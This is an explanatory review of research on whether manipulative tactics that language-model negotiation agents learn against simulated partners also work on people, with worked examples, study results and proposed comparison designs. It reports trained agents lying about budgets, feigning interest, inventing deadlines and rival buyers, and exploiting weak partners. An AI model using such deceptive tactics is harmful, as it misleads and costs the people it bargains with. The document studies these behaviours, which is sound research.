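# Measuring whether manipulative tactics learned against simulated negotiation partners work on people

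## What does it mean for a manipulative tactic to transfer from simulated partners to people?

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on someone's behalf, usually by exchanging written messages and offers until the two sides agree or give up. Many recent agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers often train them by having them bargain repeatedly with a simulated partner, which is another language model or a simpler program that plays the buyer or the seller. This training makes agents better at getting good prices, but some of the tactics they learn are manipulative, such as a seller inventing a deadline or a buyer falsely claiming to have little money.

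A manipulative tactic transfers to people if it still produces its gain when a person replaces the simulated partner. A high score against the simulated partner does not show this, because the tactic's success may depend on a quirk of that model.

### A bargain over a bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates the basic problem with a buyer and a seller bargaining over a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, and the seller could sell it there for $1.00. These are their outside options, or what each gets if the talks fail (negotiation textbooks call this a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The outside option sets each party's reservation value, the worst terms it would accept, so the buyer should refuse to pay more than $2.00 and the seller should refuse to take less than $1.00.

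Any price between those limits leaves both better off than the market would. The dollar between the limits is the surplus, and the price determines how it is divided. At $1.50 they split it evenly, while at $1.80 the seller gets 80% and the buyer 20%. If the seller instead needed at least $2.00 and the buyer could pay no more than $1.00, no price would suit both, and it would be sensible to leave without a deal.

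Each side usually knows only its own limit, so what they tell each other can affect the price. A buyer who convinces the seller that $1.20 is all they can pay may well get the rice for $1.20. Both sides therefore have reason to find out the other's limit and misstate their own.

### What a price-only reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that better-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. Buyer and seller both started as the same mid-sized Qwen3 model, and only the buyer changed during training. For each of 802 products, the buyer had a secret budget and the seller a secret cost. The two talked until they struck a deal, one of them quit, or they ran out of turns. The training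 program then worked out the buyer's reward for a deal:

reward = (budget − final price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost)

The buyer model gets a reward of 1 if it pushes the price down to the seller's cost, and 0 if it spends its whole budget or leaves without a deal. It loses a full point if it offers more than its budget. The training algorithm compares the rewards from several attempts and adjusts the model towards what it wrote in the higher-scoring ones.

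One of the published dialogues concerns a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, revealed its $56 maximum on its next turn and paid it, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25, then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher." This was untrue, and its private notes from the same turn describe $35 as still under its budget. The seller accepted the $30 offer, which gives a reward of about 0.79 by the formula.

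Suppose the buyer had said instead that a shop down the road sells the same bottle for $30. That is a good argument if it is true and a lie if the buyer made the shop up. Either way, a seller who gives in at $30 produces the same reward of 0.79, because the reward depends only on the price, not on what anyone said. Training on this reward strengthens whatever moves this particular seller, which can include honest skill. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), for example, a seller trained on a similar reward learned to probe several buyers to find out which of them could pay most.

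Training can make a model less honest even when nobody asks it to deceive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus, and had a second language model rate its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). In the setting used for training, the trained sellers raised the average price by between 35% and 47% of the surplus, and their honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72 points.

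### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief.

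Some manipulation involves no falsehood. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes two rival philosophical accounts, one treating manipulation as trickery and the other as pressure short of coercion, and argues that each fits only some of the clear cases. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include guilt trips, constant nagging and heightening someone's fear of the alternative. A rice seller who nags until the buyer pays just to end the conversation may have said nothing false. A manipulative tactic in a negotiation is therefore a move that influences the other side by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving reasons or better terms.

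These definitions come from writing about people and tend to assume intent, but researchers can use them without settling whether a language model has intentions. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words like "lying" as metaphors, and in practice researchers compare what the agent wrote with the facts in its instructions.

Some false statements are also a normal part of bargaining. American lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but the commentary to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* says that, by convention, people do not ordinarily treat a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. The American Bar Association's ethics committee took a similar view of statements about negotiating goals and of "puffing", according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement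 agreements* (2024). The cologne buyer's "I can go no higher" is unremarkable by that standard. A seller who hides a cracked frame by calling a bicycle sound has done something much worse, since the buyer has no reason to discount the claim. A study that counts every false sentence alike will not distinguish ordinary bargaining statements from this kind of deception.

Propensity is how often an agent uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much those tactics change the other side's beliefs, choices or payoff. Propensity is a weak indicator of efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues measured both with 10,101 participants, who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds or behaviour.

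Models competing against each other can also deceive more often without gaining from it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), which studied agents bidding against one another, explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving win rates. More worryingly, an agent that rarely lies could still decide the price with one well-timed lie.

### Early evidence: books, hats and balls

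People worried about transfer before today's language models existed. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 written negotiations between people for *Deal or No Deal?*, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, which added up to 10, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

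The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate the human dialogues. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning against a copy of the imitation model, which they froze because the language drifted away from English when both sides kept learning. They also added look-ahead, in which the agent drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the best expected score. Look-ahead also used the imitation model to predict what the partner would do.

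Lewis and colleagues also tried all the versions on people, who believed they were talking to other people. The scores below are averages out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
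| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the training partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues viewed the human results more favourably, and their view has some support if agents are scored relative to their human partners. The imitation agent finished 1.1 points behind its partners, while the agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts finished 0.4 ahead. But that lead came partly from lower scores for its partners, since more than four in ten of those negotiations ended with nothing for either side.

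Much of the trouble arose because the improved agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often chose to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent who would not compromise.

The agents also learned to feign interest in things they did not want, so that they could give them up later as a "concession". No one had designed this, and the human training data contained little of it, because the workers had mostly been honest. In one dialogue with a person, the agent's two hats were worth five points each and everything else was worth nothing to it. It began by asking for the hats and the books. The person refused, and the agent then let the books go and asked only for the hats. The person agreed, and the agent scored 10 to the person's 6. (The person had also said that the ball was worth nothing to them,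 when it was worth two points. Bluffing was not confined to the machine.)

That exchange shows that the feint could appear in a successful deal with a person, but little else. The person might also have agreed if the agent had asked for the hats at the start. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of feigned interest but don't estimate how much the agent gained from it.

### False urgency in EvoEmo

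In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied emotional tactics in haggling over second-hand goods and rentals. Before each message, their system told the buyer which of seven emotional states to express, such as anger or sadness. A search procedure modelled on natural selection kept the sequences of emotions that saved the buyer the most money in the fewest turns. The resulting buyers saved more than the comparison buyers in all nine pairings of three commercial models.

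Long and colleagues also report that sellers used high-pressure tactics. One threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and others made false claims about an item's condition or the demand for it. Their explanation is that an agent rewarded only for its payoff has an incentive to mention "another interested buyer" whether or not one exists, and that a language model's training data already contains many examples of such sales talk, so optimisation only has to elicit it.

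This reasoning about rewards is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The search optimised only the buyers. The sellers were unmodified models with instructions to sell at the highest possible price, so their false urgency looks more like default behaviour than a result of training. The buyers' conduct is more relevant. In one transcript, a buyer with a target price of $108 for a chandelier says that $60 is all it can afford, later adds that it would have to skip meals, and finally pays $100. However, that buyer's instructions included using emotional tactics.

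The study did not test transfer either. No people took part, and each buyer faced the same sellers in the final test as during the search. Long and colleagues argue that emotional language steers a model because the human writing it learned from links certain emotions to certain responses. If so, the models may have learned a weakness that people also have. But the three models reacted differently from one another, so their weaknesses look more like separate quirks. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust but resisted sadness and fear, DeepSeek sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers barely reacted to any fixed negative emotion.

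### Two explanations for a winning tactic

A manipulative tactic that wins against a simulated partner may be a partner-specific exploit, which relies on a weakness of one partner or group of partners and gains nothing against others. It may instead be general manipulation, which works on many kinds of partner, including people.

One of the sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained is a good candidate for a partner-specific exploit. It pushed the average price above the buyer's own limit, so the buyer typically lost money by agreeing. In the rice example, the buyer would be paying more than $2.00 for rice it could get elsewhere for $2.00. The buyer was an untrained model, and nothing in the set-up stopped it from bidding past its limit. A person who remembered the other price would probably refuse. The seller's messages may not have mattered much, since the researchers attribute the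 problem to its offers and describe its language as bland. The seller was less honest when its profits were higher, but the lies may not have caused the higher profits. Liu and colleagues prevented this kind of exploit in their own training by blocking any turn in which the seller went below its cost.

An invented deadline seems more likely to work on both simulated partners and people. The other side often cannot check it, and a person who wants the item has at least as much reason as a model to worry about losing it. Experiments would have to test whether it does.

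Partner-specific exploits and general manipulation call for different remedies. A partner-specific exploit inflates test scores. A firm that chose the agent scoring 8.3 in the table above would have got 4.6 from human partners, along with many failed deals. The remedy is a better or more varied set of training partners. General manipulation harms the people on the other side, who pay more because they believed something false or because the agent wore them down, and it looks the same as skill in the test results. More realistic training partners would not remove it and might well make it more effective, so the remedy has to change what the agent may say or what it is rewarded for. Partner-specific exploits can also harm people when the exploited model is shopping on someone's behalf, because that person then overpays.

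A tactic that fails on models can also work on people. The untrained models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study often misled their partners about their price limits, but this seems to have helped them little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers who knew both sides' limits, facing buyers who did not, got only about 29% of the surplus. One seller called $1.95 a fair price when its own floor was $1.29. The study compared informed parties with uninformed ones, not lying parties with honest ones, so the lies may have helped a little. A human shopper might believe such a claim more readily than a model does, and a safety test that used only simulated partners would have rated the tactic harmless.

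## Why might a tactic work on a simulated partner and fail on a person, or the reverse?

A tactic that works on a simulated partner will work on a person only if the person reacts in roughly the same way. Simulated partners are usually general-purpose chatbots told to play a buyer or a seller, and training makes them helpful, patient and inclined to keep a conversation going. A person in a real negotiation is spending their own money, may not want the item much, and can stop replying.

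Most checks on simulated partners test whether they talk like people, for example in message length and politeness. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that sales and negotiation depend instead on decision fidelity, which is how closely a simulated partner's decisions match those of real people. Studies with paid role-players cannot easily measure this because the instructions supply the motive, so someone assigned to book a flight never loses interest in flying.

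### Customers who lose interest

Chen had records of 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a purchase, according to payment records.

Chen's main test used 374 of these conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and stopped each one at up to three points. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. A labelling model scored this message and the parent's real one from 0 to 4 (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering, deciding to buy). Both messages followed the same history, so the difference between their scores shows how much keener the simulated parent was than the real one.

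The simulator made uninterested parents look undecided. Simulated messages scored 0.40 higher on average than real ones for parents who did not buy, but only 0.09 higher for parents who did. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the sampled real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, while the share labelled "considering" rose from 21.9% to 40.1% in simulation. Where one parent had written only "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share of messages showing a decision to buy was 4.3% in both cases, so the simulator did not exaggerate how often parents decided to buy.

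Chen also sorted 595 of the sampled points by what the sales agent had just done. Three of the six categories are below.

| Agent's last move | Considering, real | Considering, simulated | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

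An agent that learned from the simulated reactions would greatly overrate its pitches, but a pitch is not manipulative in itself. Pushing someone for an immediate decision is closer to manipulation, and the evidence that simulated customers overrate this pressure is weaker than the evidence for pitches. The difference in "considering" was about 11 points and could be due to chance, while the drop in resistance was only just statistically significant. Also, an agent rewarded only for completed deals would benefit from extra deliberation only if the simulated customer later bought something, and Chen did not run the simulated conversations to their end.

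Chen tried to correct the simulator in 200 conversations by telling it that it may be bored, curt or impatient. The error for non-buyers fell from +0.40 to +0.10, but simulated buyers became too reluctant, with an error of −0.19, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested without learning who should be, and that a prompt cannot fix this.

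That standard is probably too strict. Nobody can be sure from half a conversation who will pay, because the parents know things about their savings and their doubts that aren't in the transcript. Even a perfect simulator, whose replies matched the whole range of what such parents write at that point, would seem a little too keen compared with parents who end up not paying and a little too reluctant compared with those who do. The simulator with the extra instruction shows this pattern. About 28% of conversations ended in payment, and at that rate its two errors nearly cancel (0.72 × 0.10 − 0.28 × 0.19 ≈ 0.02), while the original simulator's errors average about +0.31. The instruction may have helped more than Chen allows, although Chen reports the reactions to pitches only for the original simulator.

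The original simulator was least reliable near the end of a conversation. Its error for non-buyers was +0.25 after 30% of the parent's messages and +0.50 after 90%. Deadlines and final offers tend to come late, so simulated partners may be worst at representing the tactics of most concern.

The study has a single author and covers one company, in a setting where parents often save face by refusing indirectly. No human checked the labels, and a labelling model could mistake a curt message for resistance. The test covers only the next message, not a whole negotiation. But the result held when Chen replaced the simulator with a model from a different developer, and when Chen replaced the labelling model. It is also consistent with Lewis and colleagues' agents losing deals when people walked away.

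### An easier customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and in up to 77.8% of tasks with some of them.

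Differences between the simulated customers and people could explain this. The simulated customers tended to give their name, order number and dates all at once, so the agent had less to find out. They were also more patient. When things went wrong, people complained, whereas simulators more often tried another approach. GPT-4o, simulating a customer, did this in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. It was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It almost never wrote a short message, while 29% of people's messages were short.

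Zhou and colleagues did not vary these differences one at a time, so their study cannot show which of them mattered. The partner's volunteering of information seems most likely to help an agent, and in a negotiation it could be very costly to the partner. The untrained cologne buyer in Liu and colleagues' study revealed its reservation value, the equivalent of an order number, in its second message. An agent that learns to ask "What's the most you could pay?" may do very well against such a partner and fail with a person.

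The participants played roles with assigned goals, so the study has the limitation Chen describes and may understate how often real customers give up. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make one simulator, GPT-5-mini, more realistic by rewriting its instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. On a sample of 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

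### Midpoints and opening offers

Models also differ from people in how they arrive at a price. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000, and each knew only their own limit. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides 100 times.

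When people negotiated with each other, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. The medians for the other two models were $226,300 and $228,500.

Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers and called its central value the anchor. People's anchors were close to $230,000, but for all four models, the buyer's anchor was $225,000, which was the seller's secret minimum. The model sellers may have revealed this figure, since Shah and colleagues report that several of the models often disclosed their limits early, against their instructions. A buyer that opens low and waits would do very well against a seller like this, but less well against a person who keeps the figure private and expects both sides to move.

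Bargaining power also had little effect on the models. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller had a good outside option and plenty of time or a poor outside option and was in a hurry. A simulated partner like this may not respond to a bluff about a rival offer that would worry a person, in which case a simulated test would understate the danger of the bluff.

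People and language models can reach similar overall results while bargaining quite differently. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study of multiplayer bargaining games in which groups of people and groups of language models created about the same total value. The models made cautious proposals, which the others usually accepted, while people conceded less and met more refusals. An agent trained among the models would have had little practice at dealing with refusals.

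Larger models have a related weakness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own private weights for the terms. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with the weight either side gave to price.

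The sellers were also easy to take advantage of. When they received a summary of the buyer's priorities, they identified those priorities correctly in their private reasoning but ended up slightly worse off than sellers without the summary. They tended to move towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return.

Training against partners like these is likely to reward extreme opening offers, whether or not the accompanying messages are persuasive. The overcharging seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained fits this pattern.

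Psychologists have long known that people anchor too, meaning that a first number pulls their later estimates towards it even when they have good reason to ignore it. Extreme openings may therefore work on people to some extent. But a person can also take offence at an absurd offer, reply with an equally absurd one, or leave. In the house negotiations, people had seen an asking price higher than any buyer could pay and still settled at a median of $230,000. This suggests that people can resist a high first number well enough to reach a balanced deal, though nobody ran the same negotiation with a different asking price, so the price may still have had some effect. Extreme openings will most likely help an agent against people, but less than they help it against models.

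### Can a model's judgement replace a person's decision?

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in how far a model influenced people and simulated versions of them. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and then debated various topics with a model that tried to change their minds. The same model also debated simulations of the five, based on their profiles. A judge model rated how far each partner had been influenced, on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.94 for people and 4.77 for the simulations, so the simulations were, if anything, slightly harder to persuade.

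This is a counterexample to the idea that simulated partners always give in more easily, but it comes from only five people and 50 conversations. Ratings of matching conversations correlated at only about 0.45, so the simulated version was often a poor guide to how a particular debate would go. Changing an opinion in a debate also has no financial consequence, unlike agreeing to a price.

Both averages also came from the judge model, not the participants. Han and colleagues tested this judge on debates from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed it. Given the whole exchange, including the poster's last message, the judge ranked successful exchanges above unsuccessful ones about 96% of the time. When a simulated poster's message replaced the real last message, this fell to about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

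The judge evidently detects a change of mind well once a person has expressed it, but it cannot correct for a simulated person who reacts differently from the real one. A judge's score is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person's decision only when the transcript contains a real person's response. In a price negotiation, the deal itself is on record, so researchers need a judge mainly to work out what the other side came to believe.

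A model could also forecast how a person will react instead of role-playing one. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some cases, the chatbot had a hidden motive. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

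The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance, but the typical error (root mean square error) was still 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Details about participants' personality and background did not consistently improve the predictions.

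Averages over the whole group were much more accurate, with every model off by less than 3 points. That is encouraging, because a study of transfer depends more on a tactic's average effect than on its effect on one person. But the forecasts also need to be equally accurate for manipulative and honest conversations, and three of the four models met that condition. The fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, made larger errors when the chatbot had a harmful motive, because it overestimated how much people would change their minds.

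Shen and colleagues tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language, and all but one of the resulting scores were essentially unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. These methods may still be good at finding manipulative wording, which is their purpose.

### Do better simulated partners help?

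If unrealistic partners are the problem, training against more realistic ones should produce agents that do better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using assistants that help people write, not negotiators. They trained copies of the same small model against different simulated users, including a chatbot instructed to play a user and the same chatbot after further training on messages that real people had sent to AI assistants. Then 283 people used the resulting assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

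The assistant trained against the role-playing chatbot won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people saw no improvement. The assistant trained against the simulator built from human messages won 58.1%.

The first assistant had done well in automated tests. Its score with its own training partner rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It also scored 72.9 with the simulator built from human messages, which was not used in its training, compared with 60.9 for the untrained model. An agent can therefore improve with unfamiliar simulated partners without improving with people. Some of the mismatch may arise because judge models gave the scores while people gave the preferences. But the same judges supplied the rewards for both trained assistants, so they do not explain why only one of them improved with people.

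Suh and colleagues trained assistants with chatbots playing the role of users. Using larger, stronger chatbots did not make the assistants significantly better on a set of tasks from real users. A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from human messages.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they had written each message. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward but realistic habits, such as changing its requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. In tests with nine simulated users not used in training either group, agents trained against this simulator did better with all nine than agents trained against GPT-5.5, with an average score of 29.5 compared with 26.1.

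Consistent gains across nine partners make it unlikely that the agents had only learned the quirks of one simulator. But all nine were models, and such gains can vanish with people, as they did for the first assistant in Suh and colleagues' study. The simulators in that study still ranked the two trained assistants correctly, which gives some reason to expect that agents trained with MIMESIS would also do better with people. Neither study involved bargaining, where a more realistic partner would also have to be willing to walk away from a bad deal.

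Phan and colleagues also report that recent simulators make τ-bench even easier than Zhou and colleagues found. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of tasks when three leading models played the customers, compared with 63.6% when people did. But 63.6% is also the figure Zhou and colleagues obtained for people with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If it is the same measurement, the better agent accounts for part of the larger gap.

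### Tactics that may work only on people

Some manipulative tactics depend on pressures that a simulated partner does not face. A model does not get tired after an hour of haggling, have other plans for the evening, or risk looking stingy in front of a shop assistant. It can write as though it felt guilty or embarrassed, but whether it then pays more depends on what it has learned about how guilty or embarrassed characters behave.

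Models sometimes respond to emotional language, as the sellers in Long and colleagues' study did when they conceded to anger or sadness, but they can also recognize it as a tactic. In a dialogue from *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a seller model deliberately acted desperate and asked for 80 units of a game currency. The buyer model described the emotional appeal as a negotiation tactic in its private notes and offered 40. The seller then begged for 50, and the buyer accepted because this was well below its maximum of 60. The begging seems to have gained the seller nothing. A sympathetic person might have paid more, though an experienced one could have reasoned as the model did.

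People's fatigue could help or hurt an agent that negotiates with them. The participants in Lewis and colleagues' study left when an agent kept repeating its demand, but leaving lost them only a few points in a game. A tenant bargaining over the only flat they can afford cannot leave so easily and may give in to the repeated demand. Tests with a simulated partner that neither tires nor leaves would not show whether to expect people to leave or give in.

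A simulated partner may also know things that the person it imitates would not. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had disagreed with a user or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one from a simulator. After a disagreement, a GPT-based simulator objected 21% of the time when the chatbot was right and 49% of the time when it was wrong. Real users objected 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. The simulator also sometimes corrected a mistaken belief that its character was supposed to hold.

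A seller who exaggerates the market price of a second-hand bicycle might fail with a model that knows what such bicycles cost and succeed with a person who does not. But neither the model nor the person can check an invented deadline or rival buyer. Simulators also vary. In Huang's study, two Claude models resembled people in objecting more often after a disagreement than after an endorsement, while the GPT-based simulator objected equally often after both. But after a disagreement, the Claude models objected 43% and 50% of the time, compared with about 21% for people. The Claude models also objected more often when the chatbot was wrong.

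There is little evidence that some tactics work only on people. The begging seller example is a single dialogue with no human buyer for comparison, and Huang's conversations were not negotiations. Neither study tried the same manipulative tactic on both people and simulated partners. The case for such tactics rests mainly on reasoning about what models lack. Several direct comparisons with people support the opposite worry, that simulated partners are too accommodating.

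## Which comparisons separate a partner-specific exploit from general manipulation?

Suppose a trained agent gets 70% of the surplus from its training partner and 48% from people. The drop could mean that its tactics failed to transfer, or that people are harder to bargain with and any agent would get less from them. To find out what training added, researchers need a baseline agent, usually the same model before training. They then pair each agent separately with the training partner, held-out models and people.

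### Two agents and three kinds of partner

For each kind of partner, the gain is the trained agent's average payoff minus the baseline agent's. The transfer ratio compares these gains:

transfer ratio = gain against new partners ÷ gain against the training partner

A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carries over, and 0 means none of it does. A negative ratio means training made the agent worse with the new partners. The figures in this example are invented, and each point is 1% of the surplus.

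| Partner | Baseline agent | Trained agent | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 50 | 70 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Held-out models | 48 | 60 | 12 | 0.60 |
| People | 45 | 48 | 3 | 0.15 |

The gain from training is 20 points against the training partner, 12 against other models, and 3 against people. So 8 of the 20 points are specific to the training partner. Another 9 carry over to other models but not to people, so they probably come from a weakness that models share.

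Separating a partner-specific exploit from general manipulation requires payoffs on a comparable scale. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure payoffs as a share of the surplus, which makes a negotiation over a bag of rice comparable to one over a house. But all the partners should also face the same scenarios.

The split also assumes that the effects are nested, meaning that whatever works on people also works on held-out models, and whatever works on held-out models also works on the training partner. This may well be false. For example, the 3 points could combine guilt-tripping, which gains 5 points from people and nothing from models, with stubbornness, which loses 2 points because people walk away. The gain of 3 would still be correct, but it would not be part of the original 20.

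The ratio can be misleadingly high when the baseline already does well against the training partner. If the baseline gets 90% of the surplus from a generous partner, training can add at most 10 points there, so an ordinary gain elsewhere will produce a high ratio. The ratio is also unstable when the training gain is small or uncertain, so researchers should report the gains alongside it.

### Making the comparison fair

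Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, carried out much of the simulated part of this design. They trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, then put each trained seller and its untrained version through the same 1,152 negotiations. Both versions had the same private priorities and faced the same two buyers, neither of which was used in training. They compared scores scenario by scenario, so it did not matter that some were more lucrative than others.

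Tabacof and Joglekar reused each of 64 random seeds across nine kinds of business and both buyers, so those 1,152 negotiations were not independent. They therefore treated the negotiations as 64 clusters when calculating the uncertainty. A study that gives the same five scenarios to a thousand people has a similar problem, because it samples very few bargaining situations.

The held-out models should come from more than one developer. One of the two buyers was a newer model related to the GPT models used in training. One of the small sellers gained mainly against that buyer, which an average over both would not have shown.

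Each agent should also be tested as both buyer and seller. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3.5-9B bargain without knowing each other's limits, the seller got about 60% of the surplus and the buyer 40%. Comparing a trained seller with a baseline buyer would therefore show a gain of about 20 points even if training had no effect. Comparing agents in the same role removes this error, and testing both roles shows whether the agent has learned to negotiate or only to sell. Tabacof and Joglekar trained and tested only sellers.

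Researchers can reset a simulated partner between agents, but a person who has just negotiated with one agent will be warier or more practised with the next. The simplest solution is to assign each person at random to one agent for a single negotiation.

The averages have to include failed negotiations. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Lewis and colleagues' agent against people from 6.2 to 6.4 in completed deals, but lowered it by 0.4 when failures were counted as zero. The transfer ratio with failures included is therefore about −0.24 (−0.4 ÷ 1.7).

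Researchers leave out human tests more often than any other part of the design. Tabacof and Joglekar ran no human tests, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) leaves them to future work.

### Simulated partners that change with the agent

Random assignment ensures that the people who meet each agent are alike on average. Simulated partners given the same instructions can still differ from one agent to the next. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out, partly from the conversation. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete with a coach who uses technical language, and someone less active with a coach who speaks in general terms.

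A simulated bicycle buyer could change in the same way. If the trained seller talks about racing frames, the model may start to play a richer buyer, whereas a real buyer's savings would stay the same. The seller's higher price will then partly reflect the simulated buyer's imaginary wealth.

Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated person about things the conversation could not have changed, such as their age or background, and comparing the answers between agents. If the answers differ by more than chance, the two agents have in effect talked to different people. In their tests, adding more of the relevant facts to the simulated person's instructions reduced the problem, while adding less relevant facts had mixed results and sometimes made it worse. In a negotiation, the relevant facts would include the buyer's budget, their outside option and how soon they need the item.

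Simulated partners might also favour one agent, for example because its style resembles their own. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three existing sets of quality checks for simulated users detected the bias. A simulated partner that passes such checks may still bias a comparison between two agents.

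### Removing one tactic

Even a clear gain against people could come from better bargaining, so it isn't enough to show manipulation. When trained at the higher of two learning rates, Tabacof and Joglekar's two larger sellers usually named six or more contract terms in their opening message, which the untrained sellers seldom did. Any gain from this would have come from fuller opening proposals rather than deception.

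A tactic-removal comparison adds another version of the trained agent, identical except that it cannot use one tactic, such as inventing a rival buyer. Suppose that in the invented example the gain against people falls from 3 points to 1 without the tactic. The tactic is then responsible for 2 points, and the last point comes from something else. The baseline's score of 45 cancels out of this calculation:

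(48 − 45) − (46 − 45) = 48 − 46 = 2

Researchers can therefore measure the tactic's effect by comparing the two versions of the trained agent directly.

Removing one tactic measures its effect only when the agent still uses its other tactics. If the agent invents both rival buyers and deadlines, removing either may change little because the other has the same effect. Removing both would measure their combined effect.

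It is hard to remove the tactic without changing anything else. An agent told not to invent rival buyers may become generally more cautious, writing shorter messages and asking for less money. The 2 points might then come from the lower asking price rather than the missing lie.

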